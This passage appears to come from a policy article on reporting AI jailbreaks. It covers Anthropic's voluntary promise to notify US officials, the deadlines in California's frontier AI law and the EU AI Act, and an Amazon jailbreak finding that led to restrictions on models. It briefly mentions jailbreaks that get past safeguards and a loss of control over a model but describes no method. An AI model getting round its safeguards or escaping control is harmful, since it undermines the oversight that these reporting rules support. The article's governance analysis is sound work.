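After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so the government could test them. The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. The promise would be more useful if it set a severity level and a deadline for reporting.

Legal duties to report an incident mostly depend on harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The European Union's AI Act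 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone is hurt will usually fall outside both definitions. Amazon's finding would probably not have triggered either duty, even though it led the US government to restrict two models. But if a jailbreak has contributed to an injury or an attack on infrastructure, the reporting period may start before the operator finishes its analysis, so the operator should decide in advance who will check the legal definitions and who will contact the authorities.
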